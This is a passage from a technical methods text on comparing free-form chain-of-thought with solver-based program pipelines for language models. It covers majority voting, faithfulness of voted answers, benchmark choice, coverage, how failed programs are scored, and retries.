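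The log for every call should record the number of input, cached input, output and hidden reasoning tokens, along with solver time and start and finish times. Readers with different prices or hardware can then redraw the curves in another unit. If the accuracy gap changes sign with the unit, the published result should give both versions and state which resource each one holds equal.

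## Majority voting and how it changes the gap

An equal-budget baseline usually uses its extra tokens to draw more samples and take a majority vote. Voting can also change the accuracy gap when both systems use it. The accuracy gained from voting depends on how each system's errors are spread across the questions, which can differ completely between two systems with the same accuracy.

### Counting answers

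Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for chain-of-thought. The model gets an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and writes several chains. Its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a token other than the likeliest one, is above zero, so the chains differ. A script then reads the final answer from each chain, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent answer:

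voted answer = the value a that maximises Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where aᵢ is the answer in sample i. If five chains about the car park end in 5, 5, 6, 5 and 1, the vote returns 5. The winner needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half.

In a solver pipeline, the model writes several programs, the solver runs each one, and a script counts the outputs. Programs with different text count as votes for the same answer if they return the same value. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) removed programs with invalid syntax before counting.

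### The mathematics of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is right with probability p. With an odd number k of samples, the vote is right with probability

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k samples are right. With 5 votes, a 60% chance per sample becomes 68.3%, and a 40% chance becomes 31.7%. With 41 votes, they become about 90% and 10%. Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 study compared strategies at equal budgets, use the same model to explain why voting works. As the number of samples grows, the vote ends up always right on questions where p is above 0.5 and always wrong where it is below. The approach is slow when p is close to 0.5.

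The value of p differs from question to question, and a benchmark score reports only its average. These three invented systems all score 60% on yes-or-no questions with a single sample:

| System | One sample | 5 votes | 41 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 68.3% | about 90% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
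| Right 90% of the time on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 57.7% | about 50% |

If the first system is free-form reasoning and the second is a constrained pipeline, changing only the number of samples moves the accuracy gap from zero with one sample to +8.3 points with 5 votes and about +30 with 41. Swapping the two systems reverses the signs.

Majority voting can also separate two systems when one of them writes programs that sometimes fail to run. Suppose a free-form system and a solver pipeline each have a 42% chance of answering any given yes-or-no question correctly with a single sample. The free-form system always answers, so 58% of its votes are wrong, and taking the majority of 5 votes lowers its accuracy to 35%. The pipeline's programs run only 70% of the time, but 60% of those that run are right. If the script drops the failures and breaks ties at random, 5 samples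 raise the pipeline's accuracy to 64%. The gap goes from zero to −29 points because a failed program casts no vote, while a wrong answer counts as a vote against the correct one.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and whose wrong answers are scattered. If ten wrong answers get 7% each, a large vote will nearly always be right. But a model that is right 40% of the time will nearly always lose a large vote if a single wrong answer gets 45%. The guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples is true only for questions where the right answer is the most likely one.

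Hard questions often don't meet that condition. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama 3 8B, but it lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the individual questions, respectively. Those shares overstate the harm because they count even a question whose accuracy falls from 3% to zero. Still, the worst-hit question lost 47 points for Qwen, and a few gained as much as 66.

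### Lyu and colleagues' results under both decoding methods

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* is the historical test case because Lyu and colleagues ran both their solver pipeline and free-form prompting with and without a majority vote. In the pipeline, Codex writes code in a language that depends on the task, with plain-language subquestions as comments. They compared this with three ways of prompting Codex in ordinary text: direct answers, chain-of-thought and Least-to-Most prompting.

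They ran each method first with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, giving one fixed reply, and then with a majority vote over 40 samples. Voting changed the gap in different directions on these three of their ten benchmarks. CLUTRR contains family-relation puzzles that ask how two people in a short story are related.

| Benchmark | Decoding | Chain-of-thought | Solver pipeline | Accuracy gap |
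|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Greedy | 63.3% | 72.3% | −9.0 |
| GSM8K | 40 votes | 78.0% | 80.0% | −2.0 |
| StrategyQA | Greedy | 72.5% | 63.0% | +9.5 |
| StrategyQA | 40 votes | 79.8% | 65.2% | +14.6 |
| CLUTRR | Greedy | 48.5% | 58.9% | −10.4 |
| CLUTRR | 40 votes | 45.7% | 71.9% | −26.2 |

On GSM8K, prose gained about twice as much from voting as programs did. A likely reason is that arithmetic slips produce many different wrong numbers, so voting discards them, while the interpreter had already prevented most of these slips in programs. On StrategyQA, the pipeline gained only 2.2 points. A yes-or-no question has only one possible wrong answer, so errors can't split the vote among several. Many of the questions also depend on facts that are hard to write as a program, so repeated translations may well have failed in the same way. On CLUTRR, voting lowered the accuracy of prose, which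 suggests that Codex often gave the same wrong relation. Its faulty programs must have agreed with each other less often, or crashed more often. These explanations fit the averages, but testing them would require the 40 individual answers to each question.

The headline gains are relative and come from greedy decoding. The 21.4% gain on relational inference is a gain of 10.4 points on CLUTRR, from a base of 48.5%. The voted scores would have given a relative gain of 57%. The 6.3% gain on maths is 4.5 points, averaged over five benchmarks. The 5.5% gain on multi-hop questions is an average of 4.2 points, across results that range from the loss on StrategyQA to a gain of 21.7 points on questions about dates. Lyu and colleagues also report what were then the best few-shot results on seven datasets, using Codex and GPT-4. These records are weak evidence about the gap, because the previous records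 may belong to different models.

Both systems got 40 samples, but not necessarily the same number of tokens. If the programs and their comments were longer than the prose chains, the pipeline used more tokens.

Another problem is that Lyu and colleagues probably took their voted chain-of-thought scores on five benchmarks, including GSM8K and StrategyQA, from an earlier paper. The scores match, to the decimal, those that Wang and colleagues published for Codex in 2022, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The greedy scores don't match (63.3% on GSM8K, against 60.1% in the 2022 paper), so Lyu and colleagues apparently ran that baseline themselves. If so, part of the move from −9.0 to −2.0 could come from a change of baseline. The 2022 samples used a temperature of 0.7, while the pipeline's used 0.4. Wang and colleagues found voting fairly robust to such settings, so the effect may be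 small. It can't explain the CLUTRR result, because they didn't test on CLUTRR.

Greedy decoding isn't quite the right starting point for measuring the effect of a vote either. The formula above starts from a random sample, and random samples are usually less accurate than the greedy reply. Chen and colleagues measured all three, with 8 samples per vote:

| Model | Test set | Greedy | One random sample | 8 votes |
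|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | GSM8K | 85.7% | 82.9% | 90.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | MATH | 30.8% | 28.0% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 73.4% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MATH | 33.2% | 26.3% | 38.0% |

Majority voting raises GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.1 points over the greedy reply and by 10.0 points over a randomly sampled reply. Sampling may reduce accuracy more for programs than for prose, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. If so, a comparison of greedy and voted accuracy mixes that loss with the effect of voting.

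### Faithfulness of a voted answer

In the single-sample pipeline, the system returns the output of the one program the user sees. With a vote, each program still explains its own output, but the system returns an answer because more programs produced it than any other answer.

Suppose 25 of 40 programs for the car park return 5, and the other 15 subtract the new cars and return 1. The system returns 5 and shows the user one of the 25 programs. If someone edits that program so that it returns 6, the system still returns 5, because 24 votes beat 15. The answer therefore doesn't depend on the steps shown, so the voted pipeline isn't faithful by construction when the explanation is a single program. It would be if the explanation consisted of all 40 programs and the vote count, but few people would read all that, and it still wouldn't explain why the model wrote 25 programs that return 5 and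 15 that return 1.

Programs in the winning group can also reach the same answer through different reasoning. One may get 5 by adding 3 and 2, and another through two mistakes that cancel out. The script counts both as votes for 5. If it then shows a program picked at random from the group, the user may see the faulty program next to a correct answer.

Free-form chains also have this problem, and their answers don't always follow from their steps. The chain about John's lego sets would have counted as a vote for 0, although its steps didn't lead to that answer. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that agreement between samples doesn't guarantee that the selected response is coherent.

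Voting probably can't make the chains themselves more faithful, because the model writes each one the same way however many others there are. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, reports that it did for one model. He asked four models 100 GSM8K questions and counted a chain as faithful if the model gave a different answer when told to skip the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27 with one sample, 0.89 with five and 0.66 with twenty, while the other three models moved by about 0.1 or less. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when made to produce several chains. But he scored each chain separately and averaged the scores, so the number of chains should affect the result only by chance. Claude's voted accuracy of 74.3% also isn't a possible score on 100 questions, so some replies were probably missing. Faulty data seems a better explanation for Claude's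 scores than a change in how it reasoned.

A comparison of accuracy and faithfulness therefore has to take both from the same arm. On CLUTRR, the pipeline's accuracy is 71.9% when it selects its answer by majority vote and 58.9% when one program determines the answer.

### Answers that are hard to count

Majority voting has to count equivalent answers together. Suppose ten chains answer a maths problem, and three write 0.5, three write 1/2 and four write 2. A script that compares text returns 2, although six of the chains found one half. The answer reader therefore has to convert answers to a standard form before the vote, not only before scoring.

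Majority voting doesn't work for summaries or long explanations, because no conversion will make the answers match. Chen and colleagues proposed universal self-consistency, which puts all the responses into one prompt and asks the model to select the one most consistent with the rest. With 8 samples, this method did nearly as well as voting on tasks where both were possible. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 77.8% on GSM8K with universal self-consistency and 78.5% with majority voting. On a set of database queries, it scored 45.5% with universal self-consistency and 45.6% with a vote over executed results. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions, universal self-consistency raised PaLM 2-L's truthfulness score from 62.1 to 67.7. But its accuracy on GSM8K fell when the model had 16 responses to compare, perhaps because models don't count reliably or use long prompts well.

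Researchers still divide the work this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) takes a majority vote when answers come from a fixed set and has a model choose among free-text answers. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) does without the selector model. It turns each response into a vector, so that responses with similar meanings lie close together, and looks for the densest group.

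If a pipeline's outputs can be counted but free-form replies need a selector, the measured gap includes the selector's mistakes. Using the selector on both sides doesn't fully solve this, because it may treat the two kinds of output differently. In examples from *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model compared maths answers step by step but chose between code responses without this comparison. A fairer design extracts a short final answer from every response and gives the selector only those answers. The selector also adds an unstructured model call at the end of the pipeline, so the choice of one program over another no longer rests on a count that someone could check.

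### What voting adds for models that reason at length

Majority voting over 40 samples raised Codex's score on GSM8K by 17.9 points in 2022. Recent gains on similar tests are much smaller. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples, using about 15 times as many tokens. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA with 20 samples, which is one question out of 250. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, and Loo argues that extra samples add noise once a model is reliable. But a second model chose the answers in that study, so the selector may have caused the decline, as it may have in Chen and colleagues' test with 16 responses.

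Small gains are to be expected from a model that is nearly always right. Gemini 2.5 Pro could only have gained 2 points, and it gained 1.6 of them. A better measure is the share of errors that voting removes:

share of errors removed = (voted accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (1 − single-sample accuracy).

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the effect of majority voting on models that reason at length and models that don't. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points with long reasoning and 3.5 points without it, removing about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other test sets, voting removed 16.3% of the errors with long reasoning and 9.1% without it.

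Althoubi also ran two Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights fixed. With reasoning on, wrong answers to the same problem matched more often in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3 32B on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.30 to 0.49, which makes a wrong majority more likely on a hard problem. But the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. This left far fewer problems on which the pattern of errors could matter, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

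Althoubi tested 280 combinations of method, model and test set, and weighting votes by the model's confidence was never significantly better than a plain count. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, had more success by regenerating part of each chain and giving more weight to answers that reappear. Across five reasoning models, this method needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which plain voting levels off. At an equal token budget, a free-form baseline with this kind of vote could be noticeably stronger than one with a plain count.

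None of these studies included a solver pipeline, so they don't show whether programs written by a recent reasoning model gain more or less from a vote than its prose does. They do suggest what to expect if the two gain equally. If voting removes the same share r of the errors on each side,

voted gap = (1 − r) × single-sample gap.

If free-form reasoning is 95% accurate, a pipeline is 88% accurate, and voting removes a quarter of the errors from each, their accuracies rise to 96.25% and 91%, and the gap shrinks from 7 points to 5.25. A shrinking gap therefore doesn't show that voting removes a larger share of the pipeline's errors. In Lyu and colleagues' GSM8K results, voting removed 40% of the errors made with prose reasoning and 28% of those made with programs, compared with greedy decoding. On CLUTRR, it removed 32% of the errors made with programs but increased those made with prose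 by about 5%.

### Which arms to report

Both systems need a score in every row of this table:

| Arm | What its gap measures |
|---|---|
| One greedy reply | The difference between systems that answer once, and the link to older studies |
| One random sample, at the voting temperature | The starting point for the effect of the vote |
| Vote over equal numbers of samples | How differently the errors of the two systems are spread |
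| Vote at equal cost | The choice facing a user with a fixed budget |

The last three rows use one pool of samples per system. The average accuracy over the whole pool is a more stable estimate of single-sample accuracy than one run. Odd numbers of votes, such as 5, 11, 21 and 41, avoid ties on yes-or-no questions. Both systems need the same rule for breaking other ties, preferably a random choice. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, majority voting always broke ties by taking the earliest tied answer, and ties caused a notable part of its disagreements with the selector.

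The published data should show how many samples gave each answer to each question and, separately, how many programs failed to run. Readers can then see how often the correct answer got the most votes, how often the winning answer led only narrowly, and what the gap would be if each failed program counted as a wrong vote. If a study reuses a baseline from an earlier paper, it should take both the single-sample and voted scores from that paper.

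## Choosing the problems and counting the failures

A pipeline that votes over many programs can drop the ones that don't run. When a pipeline writes only one program, researchers have to decide how to score a failure. The effect of that decision depends on the questions, because models can turn some kinds into working code almost every time and others only rarely. The choice of questions also changes the accuracy gap directly, because a solver is far better than a language model at some kinds of work and no help with others.

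### Questions that suit a solver

Researchers have mostly tested solver pipelines on questions that include all their rules and have a single checkable answer. For example, if each cat is a carnivore and Fae is a cat, is Fae a carnivore? The text contains everything the program needs, so the translation stage is little more than transcription. In some of these test sets, including PrOntoQA, software generated the sentences, so translating them into formulas is close to reversing a template.

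Once the program exists, the solver does the search, which is the part language models do least reliably. ZebraLogic, for example, gives clues about a row of houses and asks for each house's owner, pet, favourite drink and so on. With H houses and F features there are (H!)^F possible arrangements, which is 4 for the smallest puzzles (two houses, two features) and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for the largest (six of each). A solver tries a value, works out what follows and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A model reasoning in prose has to write out each attempt.

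### GPT-4o on puzzles and on stated facts

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares chain-of-thought with programs in Python or Prolog, a logic programming language, using OpenAI's GPT-4o on five test sets. Some prompts included one worked example. In GSM-Reversed, the model gets the answer to a school maths problem and must find one of the original numbers. GSM-Hard replaces a number in each problem with a random larger one of up to seven digits. In EntailmentBank, the model must give the steps that lead from known facts to a conclusion.

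| Test set | Free-form | Solver pipeline | Solver setting | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.7% | Python, no example | +6.9 |
| GSM-Reversed | 90.3% | 87.8% | Prolog, one example | +2.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1% | 78.0% | Prolog, one example | −8.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 71.7% | Python, one example | −43.5 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% | Prolog, no example | +54.4 |

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps only when a problem needs a lot of search and little implicit reasoning. A small change to the questions can reverse the result. The questions in the two school maths sets differ only in the size of a number, but with Python and no examples, the gap is +6.9 points on GSM8K and −6.6 on GSM-Hard.

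A study that combined ZebraLogic and EntailmentBank could report almost any gap. If w is the share of ZebraLogic questions,

average gap = w × (−43.5) + (1 − w) × 54.4,

which is zero when w is about 56%. Even with the questions fixed, the method of averaging matters. He and Wang used 1,000 ZebraLogic puzzles and 300 EntailmentBank problems. Averaging the two test sets equally gives a gap of +5.5 points, while pooling all 1,300 questions gives −20.9.

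An average gap of zero would also be a poor guide to choosing a method. At the 56% mix, each method scores about 52%. A system that sent the puzzles to the solver and the other questions to free-form reasoning would score about 76%, and it is easy to tell a house puzzle from a question about plants and carbon dioxide.

These two results don't come from the same pipeline, however. On ZebraLogic the model wrote Python after seeing an example, and on EntailmentBank it wrote Prolog without one. He and Wang also ran the other settings on ZebraLogic:

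| GPT-4o on ZebraLogic | Easy puzzles | Hard puzzles | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 77.9% | 8.9% | 28.2% |
| Prolog, no example | 64.6% | 15.0% | 28.9% |
| Python, no example | 69.7% | 26.5% | 38.1% |
| Prolog, one example | 96.8% | 44.0% | 58.8% |
| Python, one example | 96.4% | 62.1% | 71.7% |

Without an example, as on EntailmentBank, the solver's lead on ZebraLogic falls from 43.5 points to 0.7. ZebraLogic would then have to make up about 99% of the mix to cancel the solver's loss on EntailmentBank. Most of the solver's advantage on the puzzles therefore depended on the example, which showed the model how to turn each clue into one constraint and leave the search to the library. Without it, GPT-4o tended to write step-by-step code that skipped some of the reasoning. Nobody knows how much a similar example would have raised the 27.4% on EntailmentBank.

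The measured gap also depends on how hard the puzzles are. Without an example, both kinds of program did worse than free-form reasoning on easy puzzles and better on hard ones. ZebraLogic has 40 puzzles of each of 25 sizes, so the overall scores weight each size equally. A benchmark with more two-house puzzles could have put free-form reasoning ahead of both kinds of program.

The strength of the model can also reverse the result. CodeLlama 13B, a small open model trained on code, scored 22.1% on GSM8K in prose and 38.9% with Python, a gap of −16.8 points on a test where GPT-4o did better in prose. GPT-4o is also old now, and its free-form score on ZebraLogic is a poor guide to newer models. Amonkar and colleagues tested three recent reasoning models that worked out complete answers before writing their programs. Only 2% to 13% of the answers that could be checked were wrong, depending on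 the model. A solver has much less room to improve on models like these, at least on puzzles of this size.

### Where chain-of-thought helps

A benchmark can also show a small gap because it barely tests reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied which tasks models answer more accurately with chain-of-thought than directly. They collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. In the papers, chain-of-thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

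They count a problem as symbolic if people agree on a natural formal system for it. Arithmetic qualifies, but a question about where on a river you could hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day doesn't, even though someone could build a physical simulation of it. The distinction also holds within a benchmark. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, 94% of Llama 3.1 70B's gain from chain-of-thought came from the 11% of questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

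Sprague and colleagues then split the work on symbolic problems into writing a plan and carrying it out. Chain-of-thought mainly helped models carry out the plan, and in most settings a solver did this better. So a solver often helps even more on the tasks where free-form reasoning helps most. This is a good reason to expect solver pipelines to do well on maths and logic benchmarks, but it is little evidence of how they would do on other kinds of question.

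On commonsense questions, direct answers were about as accurate as chain-of-thought answers. If a solver pipeline trails chain-of-thought on such a test, the gap mostly measures the accuracy the model loses by turning what it already knows into a program. A third arm in which the model answers without reasoning would reveal this. If its score matches the chain-of-thought score, the test can't show much about either way of reasoning.

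Open-ended questions are harder still to include. Sprague and colleagues tried BiGGen Bench, where models write long answers that another model grades from 1 to 5. Asking the model to plan before writing helped only slightly. A solver has no obvious way to produce such an answer, so a comparison here would need a different constraint, such as isolated subquestions.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Most current models have had far more training in reasoning at length, so the pattern may be weaker for them, particularly on commonsense questions that the older models answered badly.

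### Facts the question leaves out

Some questions have a clear answer but don't state everything needed to reach it. He and Wang found that programs often omitted rules that a reader takes for granted, and that models also mistranslated sentences with several clauses or with words such as "possible" and "necessary". A program that omits such a rule can still run, and nothing then indicates that the solver's premises are incomplete.

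StrategyQA is the one benchmark on which Lyu and colleagues' solver pipeline lost to chain-of-thought. Chain-of-thought consistently helped 10 of the 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested on it. Lyu and colleagues examined a sample of questions that only chain-of-thought got right, and found that the pipeline failed mainly because of Datalog syntax errors and mistakes in knowledge retrieval.

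These two causes have different remedies. The solver reports syntax errors, so a retry or a model with more training in Datalog could remove many of them, but a wrong fact produces no error message. For example, in the question about whether an apple sinks, a program that gave the apple a density of 1.2 grams per cubic centimetre would run and return "yes".

Models also recall facts wrongly in free-form reasoning, but the answer doesn't have to follow from those facts. A chain may state the wrong density and still end with "no", because many of the model's training texts describe apples floating. On knowledge questions, free-form reasoning can therefore be more accurate for the same reason that it is unfaithful. Lyu and colleagues' sample can't show how often this happens, because it left out the questions that only the pipeline got right.

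Outside knowledge can raise a model's score even on a logic benchmark such as FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote around real-world topics. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, had models reason in a semi-formal notation that tracks the rules used and the facts derived. This method beat ordinary chain-of-thought on three logic benchmarks, by 15 to 22 points on one of them, but tended to do worse on FOLIO. On a question about the tennis player Djokovic, chain-of-thought used the fact that he is a famous athlete, which the problem didn't state, while the structured version used only the given rules. If the task is to reason from stated premises, chain-of-thought got credit for an answer that relied on a fact it shouldn't have used.

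Legal questions raise a similar problem. *Know Your Limits* (2026) compares language models with Z3, a solver, at deciding whether a legal conclusion follows from a given text. Z3 labelled a substantial share of cases "neutral" because the text didn't contain enough information. A lawyer might well prefer that label, but a benchmark whose labels assume ordinary background knowledge counts it as an error. For several models, accuracy was highest when the model both translated the text into logic and judged the result.

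### Questions that are too easy or picked to fit

If free-form reasoning scores 99%, a pipeline can lead by at most 1 point, although it could trail by 99. This problem is already common on logic benchmarks. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate problems into four formal languages. These are the best scores for two of the models on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, another set of generated logic problems:

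| Model | Best chain-of-thought score | Best score with first-order logic | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 86.6% | 100.0% | −13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.8% | 100.0% | −0.2 |

The gap of −0.2 doesn't show that the solver adds nothing to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, only that these problems are too easy to tell. (The table also flatters the solver, which had eight styles of prompt to choose from while chain-of-thought had one.)

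Easy questions shrink a gap even when the overall score is well below 100%. If both methods always answer a share s of the questions correctly,

measured gap = (1 − s) × gap on the remaining questions.

If both methods correctly answer the same 80% of questions, a 15-point gap on the rest becomes 3 points overall. Fan's JSON results fit this pattern, with far larger losses on hard competition problems than on GSM8K. Questions that neither method can answer also shrink the measured gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet in prose and CodeLlama with Python both scored zero on ZebraLogic's largest puzzles, so those puzzles can't show which is more accurate.

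Researchers can also bias the sample by removing questions that don't suit a method. Beiser and colleagues left FOLIO out for two of their languages because those languages can't realistically express its problems. That was sensible, and they disclosed it, but the results for those languages apply only to the kinds of problem they can express. The bias is harder to spot when someone removes such questions while building a benchmark. The pipeline then appears to translate every question, because the ones it failed on were removed before the count.

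Filtering by difficulty creates another bias. Suppose free-form reasoning and the pipeline each have an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. To make the test hard, a researcher keeps only the questions that free-form reasoning got wrong. If the researcher reuses those replies, free-form reasoning scores zero and the pipeline scores 80%. Fresh free-form replies would also score 80%, so the whole gap comes from the filter. It is safer to select hard questions using a model that is not part of the comparison.

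### What a failed program scores

Coverage is the share of questions for which a pipeline produces a valid, executable reasoning structure. Let c be the coverage, P the pipeline's accuracy on covered questions and U its accuracy on the rest. Then

pipeline accuracy = c × P + (1 − c) × U.

U depends on how researchers treat failures. Suppose the pipeline covers 70% of the questions and gets 95% of those right. Free-form reasoning gets 85% of the covered questions and 60% of the others right, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 77.5%.

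| Treatment of the 30% that failed | Pipeline | Free-form | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the pipeline's score only | 95.0% | 77.5% | −17.5 |
| Dropped from both scores | 95.0% | 85.0% | −10.0 |
| Replaced by the free-form answer | 84.5% | 77.5% | −7.0 |
| Replaced by a random guess among three options | 76.5% | 77.5% | +1.0 |
| Counted as wrong | 66.5% | 77.5% | +11.0 |

Dropping failures from only one method's results is always a mistake, because the two methods are then scored on different questions. Otherwise, the right treatment depends on the use. Counting failures as wrong suits someone who needs an answer computed from a program every time. Someone who can pass the failures to a person needs to know the coverage and the accuracy on covered questions.

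Falling back on free-form reasoning gives the most correct answers, but 30% of the answers are then not guaranteed to follow from the stated steps. In this example, about a fifth of the correct answers are among that 30%. Users can allow for this only if the system marks which answers came from the fallback.

A fallback also makes a pipeline look less costly than it is. Since both sides give the same answers on uncovered questions, those questions cancel out:

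gap with fallback = c × (free-form accuracy on covered questions − P).

Here the gap is 0.7 × (85 − 95) = −7 points. The gap shrinks towards zero as coverage does, so a pipeline whose programs never ran would show no loss of accuracy.

Coverage is also a limited measure. A program counts as covered if it runs, even if it omits a rule or merely prints an answer the model worked out elsewhere. Some systems also translate only part of a question. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) describes one that converts high-confidence passages into logic and leaves ambiguous ones in ordinary language. For such a system, researchers need to report how many steps a solver carried out, because a count of covered questions would not show that some were only partly translated.

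### How published studies treated failures

In *LOGIC-LM*, Pan and colleagues fell back on the chain-of-thought answer when errors stopped a program from running. They also published the share of programs that ran and the accuracy of those programs, so readers can recalculate the gap with failures counted as wrong. The results below are for GPT-4, before any attempt to repair programs. LogicalDeduction asks for the order of a set of objects, and AR-LSAT contains analytical questions from the US law school admission test.

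| Test set | Programs that ran | Accuracy of those programs | Gap with fallback | Gap with failures counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 100.0% | 83.2% | +15.6 | +15.6 |
| ProofWriter | 99.0% | 79.6% | −11.6 | −10.7 |
| LogicalDeduction | 100.0% | 87.6% | −12.4 | −12.4 |
| FOLIO | 79.9% | 80.4% | −8.3 | +6.4 |
| AR-LSAT | 32.6% | 60.0% | −8.0 | +15.5 |

How failures are handled hardly matters on the first three sets, where software generated most of the problems and nearly every program ran, but it reverses the result on the two sets that experts wrote. On AR-LSAT, the full system scored 43.0% against 35.1% for chain-of-thought, but about 55% of the system's correct answers came from chain-of-thought. With the older GPT-3.5, only 11.3% of the AR-LSAT programs ran, so the published score mostly measures free-form reasoning.

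The solver did help where it could be used, though. Dividing the fallback gap by the coverage gives a gap of about −24 points on the AR-LSAT questions with working programs and −10 on those in FOLIO. The questions with working programs don't seem to have been easier for free-form reasoning, since chain-of-thought scored about 35% both on the AR-LSAT questions whose programs failed and on the whole AR-LSAT set.

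Two other studies handled failures differently. Beiser and colleagues had no fallback and counted failures as wrong, so their overall accuracy is the share of programs that ran multiplied by the accuracy of those programs. Sprague and colleagues counted failures as wrong on school maths but replaced them with a random guess on multiple-choice logic problems. The three studies' scores on FOLIO are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

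The rule for counting failures greatly affects the gap for GPT-4o mini. In Sprague and colleagues' tests on FOLIO, the model scored 70.4% with chain-of-thought and 62.6% with the solver pipeline, a gap of +7.8 points. In the pipeline, 25.1% of programs failed and were replaced by guesses among the three options. If each guess had a one-in-three chance of being right, about 8 of the 62.6 points came from guessing. Counting failures as wrong would therefore widen the gap to about +16 points. Using the chain-of-thought answer whenever a program failed would change the gap to about −1.5 points, assuming chain-of-thought was as accurate on those questions as on the rest.

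Newer models still have this problem. In Amonkar and colleagues' experiments, 209 of 2,000 programs produced no output, and in most of these Qwen3.8 27B had called Z3 functions that don't exist. The choice of formal language can matter more than the model. In Beiser and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.8% across prompts when it wrote answer set programs (a form of logic programming) and 54.9% when it wrote first-order logic for a Python library.

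### Retrying failed programs

Pipelines can raise coverage by returning the error message to the model and asking for a new program. He and Wang did this in all their experiments, with a limit of ten attempts. They also measured accuracy with limits of one and two. On GSM-Hard, where GPT-4o scored 69.1% in prose, the results were:

| Attempts allowed | Prolog, no example | Prolog, one example | Python, no example | Python, one example |
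|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 73% | 75% | 71% |
| 2 | 63% | 77% | 76% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 78% | 76% | 73% |

For Prolog without an example, the gap falls from +20 points with one attempt to +6 with two and −2 with ten. A paper could report any of the three as the gap between prose and Prolog. Even after ten attempts, 80 of the 1,319 problems had no working program, so coverage was about 94%. Adding one worked example raised the first-attempt score to 73%, a larger improvement than nine retries gave without one.

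Retries helped much less on ZebraLogic. On 160 medium-sized puzzles, GPT-4o's score rose by at most 2 points in any setting, while CodeLlama's rose from 32% to 41% with Python. Most of GPT-4o's faulty programs presumably ran without an error message and returned a wrong arrangement.

Pan and colleagues saw the same limit when they let models revise programs that failed. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose from 79.9% to 85.8% on FOLIO and from 32.6% to 39.8% on AR-LSAT, but accuracy among running programs fell slightly. Assuming the programs that already ran stayed the same, the repaired ones were right about 73% of the time on FOLIO. This was no better than the chain-of-thought answers they replaced, although the new answers came from a solver. On AR-LSAT, the repaired programs were right about 53% of the time, well above the 35% from chain-of-thought.

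A retry that responds to an error message is legitimate because the system would receive the same message in real use, but it uses another model call. For an equal comparison, free-form reasoning needs the same compute budget. The same limit of ten attempts wouldn't be enough, since a prose reply rarely triggers a retry.

### Reporting by problem type

These problems are a reason to measure the accuracy gap separately for each type of question. Two people can label every question from its wording alone, noting whether the text states all the rules, whether answering requires outside facts, and whether it requires extensive search or heavy arithmetic. They can do this before either method is run, because labels assigned after seeing the results tend to fit those results.

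For each type, the report should state the number of questions and these four figures:

- coverage, after the first attempt and after the last retry;
- the pipeline's accuracy on covered questions;
- free-form accuracy on those same questions;
- free-form accuracy on the questions where the pipeline failed.

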